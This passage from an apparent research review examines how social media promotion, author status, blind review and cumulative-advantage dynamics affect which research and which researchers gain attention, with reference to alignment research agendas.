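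One more trial, in cardiology, isn't in the table because its researchers reported medians. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* (2023), promoted and unpromoted papers both had a median of one citation after a year. The promoted papers scored higher on Altmetric, an index of online attention that includes tweets. Slightly fewer people had saved them in Mendeley, a program researchers use to organise their reading, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

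### Promoting economists on the job market

Promotion may also affect who gets hired. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 519 economists on the 2022–2023 job market. Each candidate wrote a tweet about their main paper, and the researchers posted it from an account created for the experiment. For about half of the candidates, chosen at random, they also asked an established economist in a similar area to quote-tweet the post (share it with a comment). The 80 established economists who took part had a median of about 13,000 followers and completed 88% of the quote-tweets. Most kept their comments fairly neutral.

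The control group's tweets averaged 899 views. Promotion added 3,970, an increase of 441%. The effects on hiring were much smaller and less certain:

| Outcome | Control group average | Effect of promotion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interviews | 16.6 | +1.2 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | +1.1 | +0.1 to +2.0 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 to +0.9 |

Only the effect on campus visits was clearly significant. An extra visit is substantial, about half the advantage that candidates from top-30 universities had over the rest, but the confidence interval almost reaches zero. Only 417 candidates completed the follow-up survey, with a response rate 4 percentage points higher in the promoted group. When the researchers allowed for the worst case, in which the extra respondents were unusually successful or unsuccessful, the range of possible effects on visits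 included zero.

Women in the promoted group received 0.9 more job offers than women in the control group. The researchers suggest that promotion by others helps women more because they tend to promote themselves less. However, the researchers found no similar benefit for underrepresented groups as a whole. A result for one subgroup is also more likely to be due to chance than a result for the whole sample.

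The promoter's reputation seemed to matter more than the number of followers. Candidates whose promoters had above-average citation counts received 2.1 more campus visits than those with less-cited promoters. But candidates whose promoters had fewer followers received 1.4 more visits for tenure-track jobs than those whose promoters had more followers. Qiu and colleagues note that the less-followed economists tweeted less often, so each of their tweets may have received more attention from the right people.

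A quote-tweet from a respected economist may work partly as an endorsement, even when its wording is neutral. If views alone were responsible, the promoters with the most followers should have helped the most. Rousseau (2026) suggests another explanation in *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, a commentary on the study. Hiring committees have hundreds of applications to read in a short time, and they can learn from a quote-tweet that a candidate's research is close to that of a professor they know.

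These comparisons between promoters are weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers randomised who was promoted, but chose each promoter by comparing the candidate's abstract with the promoter's most cited papers. Candidates with highly cited promoters may have worked in areas where departments were hiring more, or where candidates were more likely to get a visit anyway.

After the researchers released an early version of the study in 2024, critics objected that helping some candidates must hurt others, because the number of jobs is limited. The researchers replied that many departments interview people they can't hire and end up with unfilled positions, so better information could increase the total number of hires, but their results don't show whether it did. In both groups, 92% of the candidates who answered the survey had found a job, and promotion had no significant effect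 on salary or satisfaction.

### Why the results differ

The effects on citations were small partly because most of the trials barely increased readership. In the public health trial, promoted papers averaged 428 downloads and the controls 423. In the neurosurgery trial, the promoted papers had slightly fewer website visits than the controls. A post from a journal's account may therefore reach hardly any new readers, but we can't tell from these trials whether more readers would lead to more citations. By comparison, papers that reached the top of arXiv's lists by chance had around 50% more early downloads, and most readers of those lists were researchers in the field.

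The tweets by Branch and colleagues briefly increased downloads. Each tweet led to an average of only 18 clicks on the link to the paper. If those clicks produced the 1.4 extra citations on Google Scholar, one click in 13 led to a citation, a rate that seems implausibly high. Tweets by other people may have contributed, or the true effect may be smaller. Large accounts also tend to have about as many followers from the general public as from science, and members of the public rarely write papers.

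Promotion could be more effective in machine learning than in these fields. Machine learning researchers use X heavily, and AK and Komatsuzaki have far larger followings than the scientists in the trials. A post can also reach readers within hours of a preprint's release, when they have few other ways to judge the paper. An effect well above 10% in machine learning would therefore not contradict the trials.

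Still, self-selection could account for most of the gap that Weissburg and colleagues found. In astrophysics, it accounted for about 8 of the 11 extra citations that went to papers whose authors aimed for the top of the list. If the split were the same for AK's choices, visibility would explain about 3 of the 10 extra citations, raising the median of 14 by roughly 20%. There is no strong reason to expect exactly that split, but a doubling in a matched comparison could be consistent with a modest effect of exposure.

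Promotion may affect hiring more than citations because hiring depends on fewer people. To gain a citation, a paper has to reach someone who is writing on a related topic and be useful to them. A campus visit can depend on whether one committee member recognises a name among several hundred applications. Alignment organisations and funders also choose among many applicants, often with little time for each, so the economics experiment may be a closer comparison for them than the citation trials. But if the quote-tweets worked because of the reputation of the researchers who posted them, the benefit would depend on having a respected researcher willing to recommend the work, and reaching a large audience without one would help much less.

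## Does an author's name change how the same work is judged?

A well-known name can attract readers to a paper, and it may also make them think better of it. Status bias is judging the same work differently according to who wrote it. Researchers can test for it by showing people identical work under different names or no name. Most such experiments took place in peer review, in fields such as finance, medicine and computer science.

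### One paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by two members of their own team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith as the corresponding author, some named Inoua and most named nobody. The team kept the paper offline until the experiment was over, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it.

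Among the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Smith's name clearly attracted reviewers, but the difference between Inoua's name and no name could easily be due to chance.

The team measured the effect on reviewers' judgement by comparing only people whose invitations had named no author, so the name could not influence who agreed to read the paper. About 100 reviewers then received each version of the manuscript.

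| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

These differences matter because the journal had published 93% of the papers it asked authors to revise. Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could have judged both from the manuscript itself. Huber and colleagues attribute the results to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the rater knows less about. They think favouritism towards a friend is unlikely, since few reviewers can have known Smith personally.

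When the invitation also named the author, as it does at many journals, Inoua's disadvantage was smaller but Smith's advantage remained. People who agreed to review a paper by an unknown author judged it more leniently, and the difference between reviews under Inoua's name and anonymous reviews was no longer statistically significant.

Because the team assigned the versions at random, the name almost certainly changed the verdict on this paper. But a test of one paper can't show how much a name would matter for others, however many reviewers took part. Reviewers were evenly split over the anonymous version, so a name could easily sway the result. It might have less effect on a paper with an obvious mistake. Few pairs of co-authors differ as much in reputation as Smith and Inoua, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Readers may also infer different national or ethnic origins from the two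 names, so part of Inoua's disadvantage could come from prejudice unrelated to scientific status.

### Many papers, with and without names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment on 500 papers at WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The organisers randomly split the reviewers into two groups, and only one group could see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly every paper had two reviewers from each group.

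The researchers modelled the probability *p* that a reviewer who could see the names would recommend acceptance:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁q + β₂w

Here *q* is the paper's quality, estimated from the scores of the reviewers who could not see the names, and *w* is 1 if the paper has a given trait, such as a famous author, and 0 if not. The full model had several such terms. Seeing a famous name multiplies the odds of a positive recommendation, p / (1 − p), by e to the power β₂. The last column of the table shows how each multiplier would change the chance of a positive recommendation for a paper that otherwise had a 30% chance.

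| Type of paper | Odds multiplier | 95% confidence interval | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top company | 2.10 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 47% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.5 | 41% |
| Top university | 1.58 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 40% |

The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, and the top universities were the 50 highest-ranked in computer science. A famous author had written at least 100 papers, three or more of them for earlier WSDM conferences. Reviewers who saw names gave almost the same average score as those who didn't. If seeing names raised the scores of well-known authors, it must have lowered the scores of others by a similar total amount.

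*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows that this model can detect bias where there is none. Suppose famous authors write better papers on average, and a paper by a famous author gets the same score as another paper from reviewers who can't see the names. Scores depend partly on luck, so the famous author's paper is probably better and was less lucky. Reviewers who can see the names would then tend to rate it higher even if they ignored them, and the difference would show up in the model as status bias.

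At WSDM, the scores two anonymous reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only about 0.38, so luck played a large part. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated reviews without any bias and found that, under plausible conditions, the test could falsely detect bias at least half the time, instead of the intended 5%. They don't claim that the WSDM finding is false. Their proposed tests compare the two groups of reviewers directly, without using one group's scores to estimate a paper's true quality.

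The two groups also chose papers differently. WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and those who saw names bid for fewer papers (an average of 19.9 instead of 24.9) and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have reviewed a paper because they already liked the author's work. However, even reviewers who could see names in the conference system read manuscripts without them, which Tomkins and colleagues think may have weakened the effect. The multipliers are therefore uncertain, and the first two problems suggest they are too high.

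Earlier experiments, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. In orthopaedics, 119 reviewers read a fabricated submission credited to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and those who saw the names judged it more favourably. At the *American Economic Review*, an experiment with 1,498 papers found no significant effect for authors at the top or bottom universities, but those at universities in between did better when reviewers knew who they were. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports little sign that an author's country or institution matters.

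In the most notorious experiment, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Nine went undetected, and the journals rejected eight of them. The result is among the hardest to interpret because nobody resubmitted the papers under their real authors' names for comparison. When NeurIPS had two committees review some submissions, one committee rejected a large share of the papers the other accepted, so some of the eight rejections could have been ordinary inconsistency.

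### Does prestige bring more citations?

After a paper is published, readers decide whether to open it and whether to cite it, and an author's name can influence the first decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, sent out announcements of new proposals that sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al.", more or less at random. Simcoe and Waguespack found that people were less likely to download a proposal when "et al." hid a high-status author's name than when it hid a low-status author's name.

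Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied citations. They looked at biomedical scientists who became Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a highly prestigious appointment, and counted citations only to papers these scientists had published beforehand. The appointment could not have improved work that was already finished. The researchers paired each paper with a very similar one by a scientist who had narrowly missed the appointment, and whose citations had followed almost the same path until then. The estimated effect is

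(W₁ − W₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where W₀ and W₁ are the citation rates of the winners' papers before and after the appointment, and C₀ and C₁ are those of the paired papers.

Citations to the winners' papers rose, but the increase was small and short-lived. It looked much larger when the researchers controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of the paper, which suggests that studies that don't control for a paper's quality overstate the effect of prestige. The increase was greatest for papers published shortly before the appointment, papers in new areas or combining several fields, and papers by less established scientists. The Scientist reported that it was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals.

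Azoulay and colleagues conclude that readers rely on status more when they are unsure how good the work is. If so, status could matter a lot in alignment, where many central claims are still untested. However, exposure could produce a similar pattern, because news of an appointment may lead people to look up a scientist's earlier papers, which would help most where few people had seen them. The study also compares winners with runners-up who were already successful, so the difference between a famous researcher and an unknown one could be larger.

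In machine learning, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, examined 17,942 papers from three leading conferences. They measured how central each author was in the network of people who had written papers together. One of their measures is

C(i) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ 1/d(i,j)

where N is the number of researchers and d(i,j) is the number of co-authorship links on the shortest path between authors *i* and *j*. Each direct co-author adds 1 to the sum and each co-author of a co-author adds ½. Central authors' papers received more citations than others from the same year, with correlations of up to about 0.40.

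Most of the association between authors' centrality and citation rank overlaps with what the papers are about. The researchers trained a language model to predict citations, mainly from titles and abstracts, and included its predictions in their analysis of papers from 2015 to 2020. These predictions, together with details such as the venue and the number of authors, explained 60.45% of the variation in citation rank, and adding the authors' centrality raised this to 60.83%. Having a co-author at least 50% more central than the first author was associated with a rise of only 2 to 4 percentile points for a typical paper.

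The effect of prestige could be larger than that small increase suggests. Jie and colleagues trained the language model on 80% of all the papers, apparently including most of those in the later analysis. The training data therefore already included how well many of them were cited, which left less for centrality to explain. Central authors may also make their topics fashionable, and that influence would be counted as an effect of content.

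The study also doesn't show that any of the effect is due to prestige. Jie and colleagues measured centrality before each paper came out, so the paper's own citations can't have caused it. But central authors may have better students, more computing power or a better sense of which problems matter, and a title and abstract reveal little about how well someone carried out the work. The researchers acknowledge that they can't firmly establish cause. They still present the results as evidence that honorary authorship (adding well-connected people who contributed little) gives papers an unfair advantage, although they had no data on who contributed what.

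### When is a track record good evidence?

Merton defended an author's reputation as a reasonable cue, and the WSDM scores show how strong this argument can be. If reviewers' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.38 between two reviewers means that only 38% of the variation in scores comes from the papers themselves. The best estimate of a paper's quality after one review is then

0.38 × (the review score) + 0.62 × (the score expected beforehand)

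Someone who knows the author's record can base the expected score on papers by similar authors. With four reviews to average, their weight rises to 0.71 and the record matters less. A hurried reading is less accurate than a careful one, so it should get less weight. A researcher with an hour to spare and fifty new papers to choose from therefore has good reason to look at the authors' names.

An author's name justifies only as much trust as their track record supports. To estimate how much that is, we could check whether papers by well-known authors later do better than other papers with the same review scores. However, success is usually measured by citations, which may also depend on the author's name.

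Using a record becomes a mistake when several people use it and someone then combines their opinions as if they were independent. Suppose a paper is as likely to be sound as unsound, so the odds are 1. The author's record doubles the odds, and three reviewers each find problems that halve them. The odds should now be

1 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ¼

which is a 20% chance that the paper is sound. But if each reviewer also takes the record into account, the doubling cancels the halving and all three reports are neutral. An editor who combines them gets even odds, or 50%. If the editor then allows for the record as well, the chance becomes 67%, even though every reviewer found problems. The editor already knows who wrote the paper and needs the reviewers to say what is in it.

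Funders and employers can make the same mistake over a longer period. A candidate may have a position at a top university because of three well-received papers. An evaluator who gives credit for the papers, the position and the citations is partly counting the same papers three times. If reviewers liked those papers because of a famous supervisor's name, the evaluator is also counting the supervisor's reputation. The economists who received more campus visits after highly cited colleagues promoted them may have benefited because the promotion gave employers useful information, because employers double-counted in this way, or both.

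An author's record is also more informative about some questions than others. It may help a reader guess whether an experiment would replicate, which is hard to judge from the manuscript. It is much less relevant to whether the figures are appropriate, yet Smith's name raised those ratings too. In alignment, a record of correct predictions or working methods would be good evidence about an author's next proposal, and much better evidence than a record of popular essays.

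### How well does blind review work?

One remedy is to hide authors' names from reviewers, which WSDM began doing in 2018 after its experiment. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that people new to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see names. The study accounted for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may also be more welcoming to newcomers in other ways.

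Reviewers can sometimes work out who wrote a paper. In a survey of three computer science conferences, 14% to 30% of reviews included a guess at the authors, and most of those guesses included at least one correct name. Reviewers therefore correctly identified an author in roughly 10% to 26% of reviews, or more if some didn't report their guesses.

Reviewers can also look up the paper. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously asked ICML reviewers whether they had deliberately searched online for any paper assigned to them. Of the 753 who answered, 269 (36%) said yes. But only 16% of reviewers answered, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Those who had searched may have been less willing to reply, because searching broke the spirit of the rules. They also did not necessarily find the paper, and some may only have been checking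 whether it had already appeared elsewhere.

Reviewers may also have seen a preprint before they were asked to review it, though this was fairly uncommon at ICML. When a paper was already online, reviewers had come across it in about 11% of cases if an author belonged to a top-ten institution and 7% if not, a small advantage for prestigious institutions.

Studies disagree about whether preprints bring status bias back into blind review. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) examined decisions at ICLR 2020 by area chairs, who weigh up the reviews. Among papers with the same average review score, area chairs were more likely to accept those from top-ten universities, as if their scores were 0.15 points higher. When the researchers also accounted for the last author's reputation, this advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

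Papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell that were on arXiv during the review period had a far larger advantage of 0.67 points, which would multiply the odds of acceptance by about five in the team's main model. For papers from other universities, in the top ten or not, being on arXiv made no significant difference.

The result for those three universities is hard to trust. Tran and colleagues singled them out because they had the largest advantages in the same set of decisions, and groups chosen that way tend to look exceptional partly by chance. Papers from Microsoft had a disadvantage of 0.50 points, which prestige can't explain. Area chairs also read the reviews, and may have learned things from them that the average score doesn't show.

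In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took five years of ICLR submissions and matched 1,486 papers that were on arXiv before the review deadline with similar ones that were not. The early papers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted. They also received about twice as many citations over three years, which suggests they were better papers. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the gap in citations from the gap in acceptance. The remaining effect was below 4 points in seven of nine versions of the analysis and not statistically significant in four.

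This reverses the method Weissburg and colleagues used for social media, which subtracted review scores from citations. Elazar and colleagues have to assume that early posting doesn't affect citations counted from the day a paper first appears, but Bagchi and colleagues estimated that in computer science it does. Acceptance may also lead to citations. If either is true, the subtraction removes part of a real effect, and the true figure lies between the corrected estimates and 10 points.

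Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference in the benefit of early posting between authors at more and less prestigious institutions, or between authors with more and fewer citations. In one comparison before the correction, the benefit was about 2 points for the top ten institutions and 12 points for the rest, the opposite of what status bias would predict. However, the margins of error overlapped, and a benefit limited to three universities could disappear in an average over ten, so the two studies are compatible. Elazar's team has the larger sample, though, and did not choose its groups after seeing which did best. Early posting probably helps a little on average, and there is no good evidence that it mainly helps famous authors.

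Until January 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics banned authors from posting preprints from a month before its submission deadlines until the end of review. Elazar and colleagues don't know whether their findings influenced the decision to drop the ban. They recommend a randomised trial of early posting.

Disagreement among reviewers is the larger problem, and it would remain even with perfect anonymity. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that verdicts depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Peer review was also better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The verdict on an unusual alignment proposal may therefore depend more on whether an editor finds a reviewer who understands the approach than on whether that reviewer knows the author's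 name.

For blind review to work, organisers also need to remove authors' names before reviewers bid for papers or agree to review. Names influenced which papers reviewers bid for at WSDM, and who agreed to review in the finance experiment. A formal venue such as the *Alignment* journal could remove names this early, but readers would still see them on publication. Forum posts and company reports usually show names from the start.

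## How can a small early lead grow into a large one?

The visibility effects in the earlier studies are mostly modest. A place at the top of a list might bring a paper a third more citations, and a tweet perhaps a tenth more. But even a small advantage could decide which of two agendas becomes popular if each new follower makes the next one easier to attract. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage, and Merton's Matthew effect can build on itself in this way. The evidence comes from mathematical models and from experiments on things like songs and guessing games, not from alignment research.

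### Two equally good agendas

Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the balls are papers and the colours are two agendas, A and B, each newcomer joins an agenda with a probability equal to its share of the existing papers:

P(next paper joins A) = a / (a + b)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of papers each agenda already has. The first newcomer is equally likely to join either. If that person joins A, the next one joins A with probability ⅔, so the chance that both join A is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The chance that both join B is also ⅓, which leaves a ⅓ chance that each agenda gets one newcomer.

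The same pattern holds for any number of newcomers. Each order in which *k* out of *n* newcomers join A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the probability that *k* newcomers join A, which is 1/(n + 1) for every *k*. After 100 newcomers, a split of 100 to 0 is therefore as likely as a split of 50 to 50.

If each agenda starts with one paper, there is a 50% chance that one of them will have at least three quarters of the papers in the long run, even though neither is better. If each starts with ten, the chance falls to about 2%, because each new paper changes the shares less. One extra paper at the start raises an agenda's expected final share from 50% to 67% when each has one paper, but only to 52% when each has ten. If agendas grow like this, exposure matters most when they are new.

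### A better agenda that starts behind

Newcomers presumably care about quality too. Suppose each agenda grows in proportion to its quality times its size. The better one has a quality of 1 and starts with one paper, while the worse one has a quality of *r* and starts with ten. If we ignore chance, their sizes at time *t* are

N₁ = exp(t) and N₂ = 10 exp(rt)

The better agenda catches up when exp((1 − r)t) = 10, or t = ln 10 / (1 − r). Each agenda then has 10^(1/(1 − r)) papers, which is 10 billion if the worse agenda is 90% as good (r = 0.9) and 100 if it is half as good (r = 0.5). For other head starts, we replace the 10 with the ratio of the starting sizes.

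| Quality of the worse agenda | Papers in each when the better one catches up, after a twofold head start | After a tenfold head start |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,000 | 10 billion |
| 80% | 32 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 100 |

The better agenda always becomes the larger one eventually, but if the difference in quality is small, this may take too long to matter. This conclusion assumes that the agendas' relative quality never changes, that neither runs out of people or problems, and that growth is exactly proportional to size. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If growth were proportional to the square root of size, an agenda with a tenfold head start and 90% of the quality would lose its lead when each agenda had about 510 papers, instead of 10 billion. If growth were proportional to the square of size, it would never lose its lead.

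An experiment on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, suggests that growth can be much less than proportional. The experimenters gave randomly chosen projects zero, one or four donations. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that projects given four donations attracted 1.91 times as many further donations as those given one. That is close to the factor of 2 that the square-root rule predicts and well below the factor of 4 that proportional growth predicts. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

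### The same songs in separate worlds

A research field has only one history, so we can't check whether its leading agenda would lead again if everyone started over. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories of a small music market. They invited 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

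The researchers ran two experiments, each with eight "worlds" of about 700 randomly assigned people. Participants in these worlds could see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each experiment also had an independent group of about 1,400 people who saw no download counts. The researchers used a song's popularity in this group to measure its quality, or more precisely its appeal to this audience.

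In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. People who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second experiment, the worlds listed songs from most to least popular. The chance rose to almost 50% for the most popular song and fell to about 5% for one of average popularity.

In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) measured how unequal the downloads were using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song has them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds that listed songs in random order and from 0.45 to 0.56 in those that sorted them by popularity. It was only 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group.

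Success was also less predictable when people could see the download counts. On average, a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than it did when the counts were hidden. Sorting the songs by popularity made the difference about 50% larger again, although this second increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs still seldom flopped and the least appealing seldom became hits, but otherwise a song could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

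Sorting songs by popularity gives the leading song a better position as well as a higher count. In the experiment with shuffled economics alerts, position alone attracted downloads, so some of the extra inequality may come from position rather than from people copying each other.

When Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants, songs' success was similarly unequal but seemed to vary less between worlds. They suspect this is because these participants listened to about twice as many songs each, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. If so, luck should matter less in a research field whose newcomers look into several agendas before choosing one.

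### Do early mistakes correct themselves?

Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They let songs build up real download counts and then reversed them, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

However, van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that the false leads were shrinking. In all 20 pairs where the reversal had put the worse song ahead, the better song was catching up. The song that fell from first place to last recovered completely. Among the later participants, it received more downloads than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

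The original experiments showed a similar trend. Van de Rijt compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world. When the songs were in random order, the average correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as if people had chosen without seeing the counts (0.79). When the songs were sorted by popularity, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the equivalent 0.75. Correction therefore seems slower when popular songs also get the best positions.

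Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on how strongly people respond to it. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose A. If a second group of the same size compromise between their own taste and the first group's choices, about 55% of them will choose A. A's overall share then falls to 75%, which gives the next group less reason to choose it, and the decline continues until B is ahead. A's lead will shrink unless newcomers choose A at least as often as earlier people did. In the urn, the two rates are equal on average, so a lopsided split has no tendency to even out.

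Van de Rijt found that social influence affected people's choices in six earlier studies, but people generally did not choose the popular option often enough to keep it in the lead when it was worse. Social influence was also present in a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, but the better option ended ahead every time.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, identify a situation in which it can be strong enough. Some people pay attention only to which option is ahead, not to how far ahead it is. Let *d* be the difference between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, and let *M* be the jump in an option's chances when it moves from just behind to just ahead. The worse option can keep a lead permanently if

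M > d

Suppose 45% of people choose the worse option when the two are tied, so *d* = 0.10. If the jump *M* is 0.20, half of it comes from going from a tie to just ahead, so 55% choose the worse option once it is narrowly in front. That is enough to sustain a small majority. The team reanalysed three experiments on political preferences, factual questions and matters of taste, and found that this condition correctly predicted most of the cases in which a worse option could stay ahead.

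Rankings could turn a small lead into a large one, because only one item can be first. In the NBER's weekly email, the paper listed first received noticeably more citations, but the paper listed second had no clear advantage. If a list puts the most popular item first, an item one vote ahead may get the whole benefit of being first.

Van de Rijt's optimistic findings also depend on conditions that may not hold for research agendas. Participants in the experiments could choose the unpopular option as easily as the popular one, and its unpopularity did not make it less useful. But a researcher may never hear of an unpopular agenda, and an agenda with few followers may lack software, supervisors and jobs. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect researchers to eventually abandon a clearly worse agenda, but less reason to expect them to discover a better one that hardly anyone works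 on.

### Copying choices without knowing the reasons

People may follow a crowd because they assume others know something they don't. In an information cascade, this assumption leads people to rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

Suppose one of two agendas is better, and each researcher receives a private signal about which it is that is right 70% of the time. The researchers choose in turn. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not the signals those researchers received, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

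The first researcher follows the signal and is wrong with probability 0.3. The second makes the same mistake after receiving another wrong signal (probability 0.3), or after receiving a correct one and losing the coin toss (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). The probability that both choose the worse agenda is therefore

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195

The third researcher should now copy the first two regardless of the private signal, because two earlier choices outweigh one signal. Every later researcher is in the same position, so a cascade toward the wrong choice has begun.

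The probability that the first two both choose the better agenda is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out and the third researcher starts afresh. The chance that a cascade will eventually form on the worse agenda is therefore

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

A thousand researchers choosing this way have a 25% chance of ending up on the wrong agenda, which is only slightly better than the 30% chance for one researcher working alone. If 100 of them had voted based on their private signals, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

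Nobody in the cascade needs to be very confident. A researcher whose own signal favours the other agenda should think there is only a 57% chance that the crowd is right. This is as true for the thousandth researcher as for the third, because the choices in between reveal nothing new. One more piece of public evidence against the crowd, as reliable as a single private signal, would change that researcher's mind. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that cascades can stop a group from learning altogether, yet mass behaviour can be fragile.

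Real people don't copy as readily as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, people in groups of 20 or 40 took turns guessing which of two urns a ball came from. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of people made the same mistake, so the wrong majority tended to shrink. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of research on how beliefs spread, Zollman (2025) points out that people who rely on their own information can help those who come after them, because their choices then reveal something new.

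Researchers can read one another's papers, so they don't have to infer the evidence from what others chose. Cascades are more plausible among newcomers who can't yet judge the arguments. Someone who joins an agenda because five respected researchers work on it might count that as five independent opinions, even if four of them followed the first.

### Can researchers share results too widely?

Even a community that shares all its evidence can settle on the wrong option. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods and learn from one another's results. When they shared results more widely, they agreed faster but were more likely to choose the worse method.

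Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with a medical example. An old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random belief about which drug is better and gives the preferred one to 1,000 patients in each round. Everyone then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the new drug works for *s* out of *n* patients, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

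(0.501 / 0.499)^(2s − n)

The expected result, 501 successes, raises the odds by less than 1%. But chance alone will often reduce the number to 485 or lower, and 485 successes cut the odds by 11%. A few unlucky rounds can therefore make the better drug look worse.

If every doctor sees every result, unlucky results from the new drug can discourage them all. They return to the old drug, and nobody produces the evidence that could change their minds. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, fewer of them see the unlucky results. The rest keep testing the new drug and may eventually persuade the others to try it again.

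Rosenstock and colleagues varied the model's settings and found that the benefit of limited sharing often disappeared. With ten doctors, the benefit was less than 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked at least 52.5% of the time. The benefit was larger when each doctor treated fewer patients per round and smaller when there were more doctors. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group chose the right drug in 99.12% of simulations and took an average of 20 rounds. The ring chose the right drug every time but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

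Restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard and the group has little data, and it can slow the group down considerably. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that it is better for some people to keep testing the option that looks worse, or for everyone to demand more evidence before giving it up. Both approaches preserve variety without hiding results.

Alignment partly resembles the difficult cases, because the field is small and experiments on current AI models provide only indirect evidence about more capable ones. However, agendas could differ in promise by far more than 0.1 percentage points. Researchers in the model can also tell whether each trial succeeded, which alignment researchers often can't.

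*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) drops that assumption. In 2,301 simulations, artificial scientists built theories of an environment they could only partly observe. They could test a theory only against the data they had collected, and they copied parts of one another's theories. When they strongly preferred theories that seemed successful, they discarded poor ones efficiently but explored a narrower range and missed better ones. They also overestimated how good their own theories were, especially in more complex environments.

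Fame played no part in these simulations, so hiding authors' names would not have solved the problem. But the artificial scientists were small neural networks following simple rules, so we can't infer from the results how large the effect would be in a real field.

### The case for concentration

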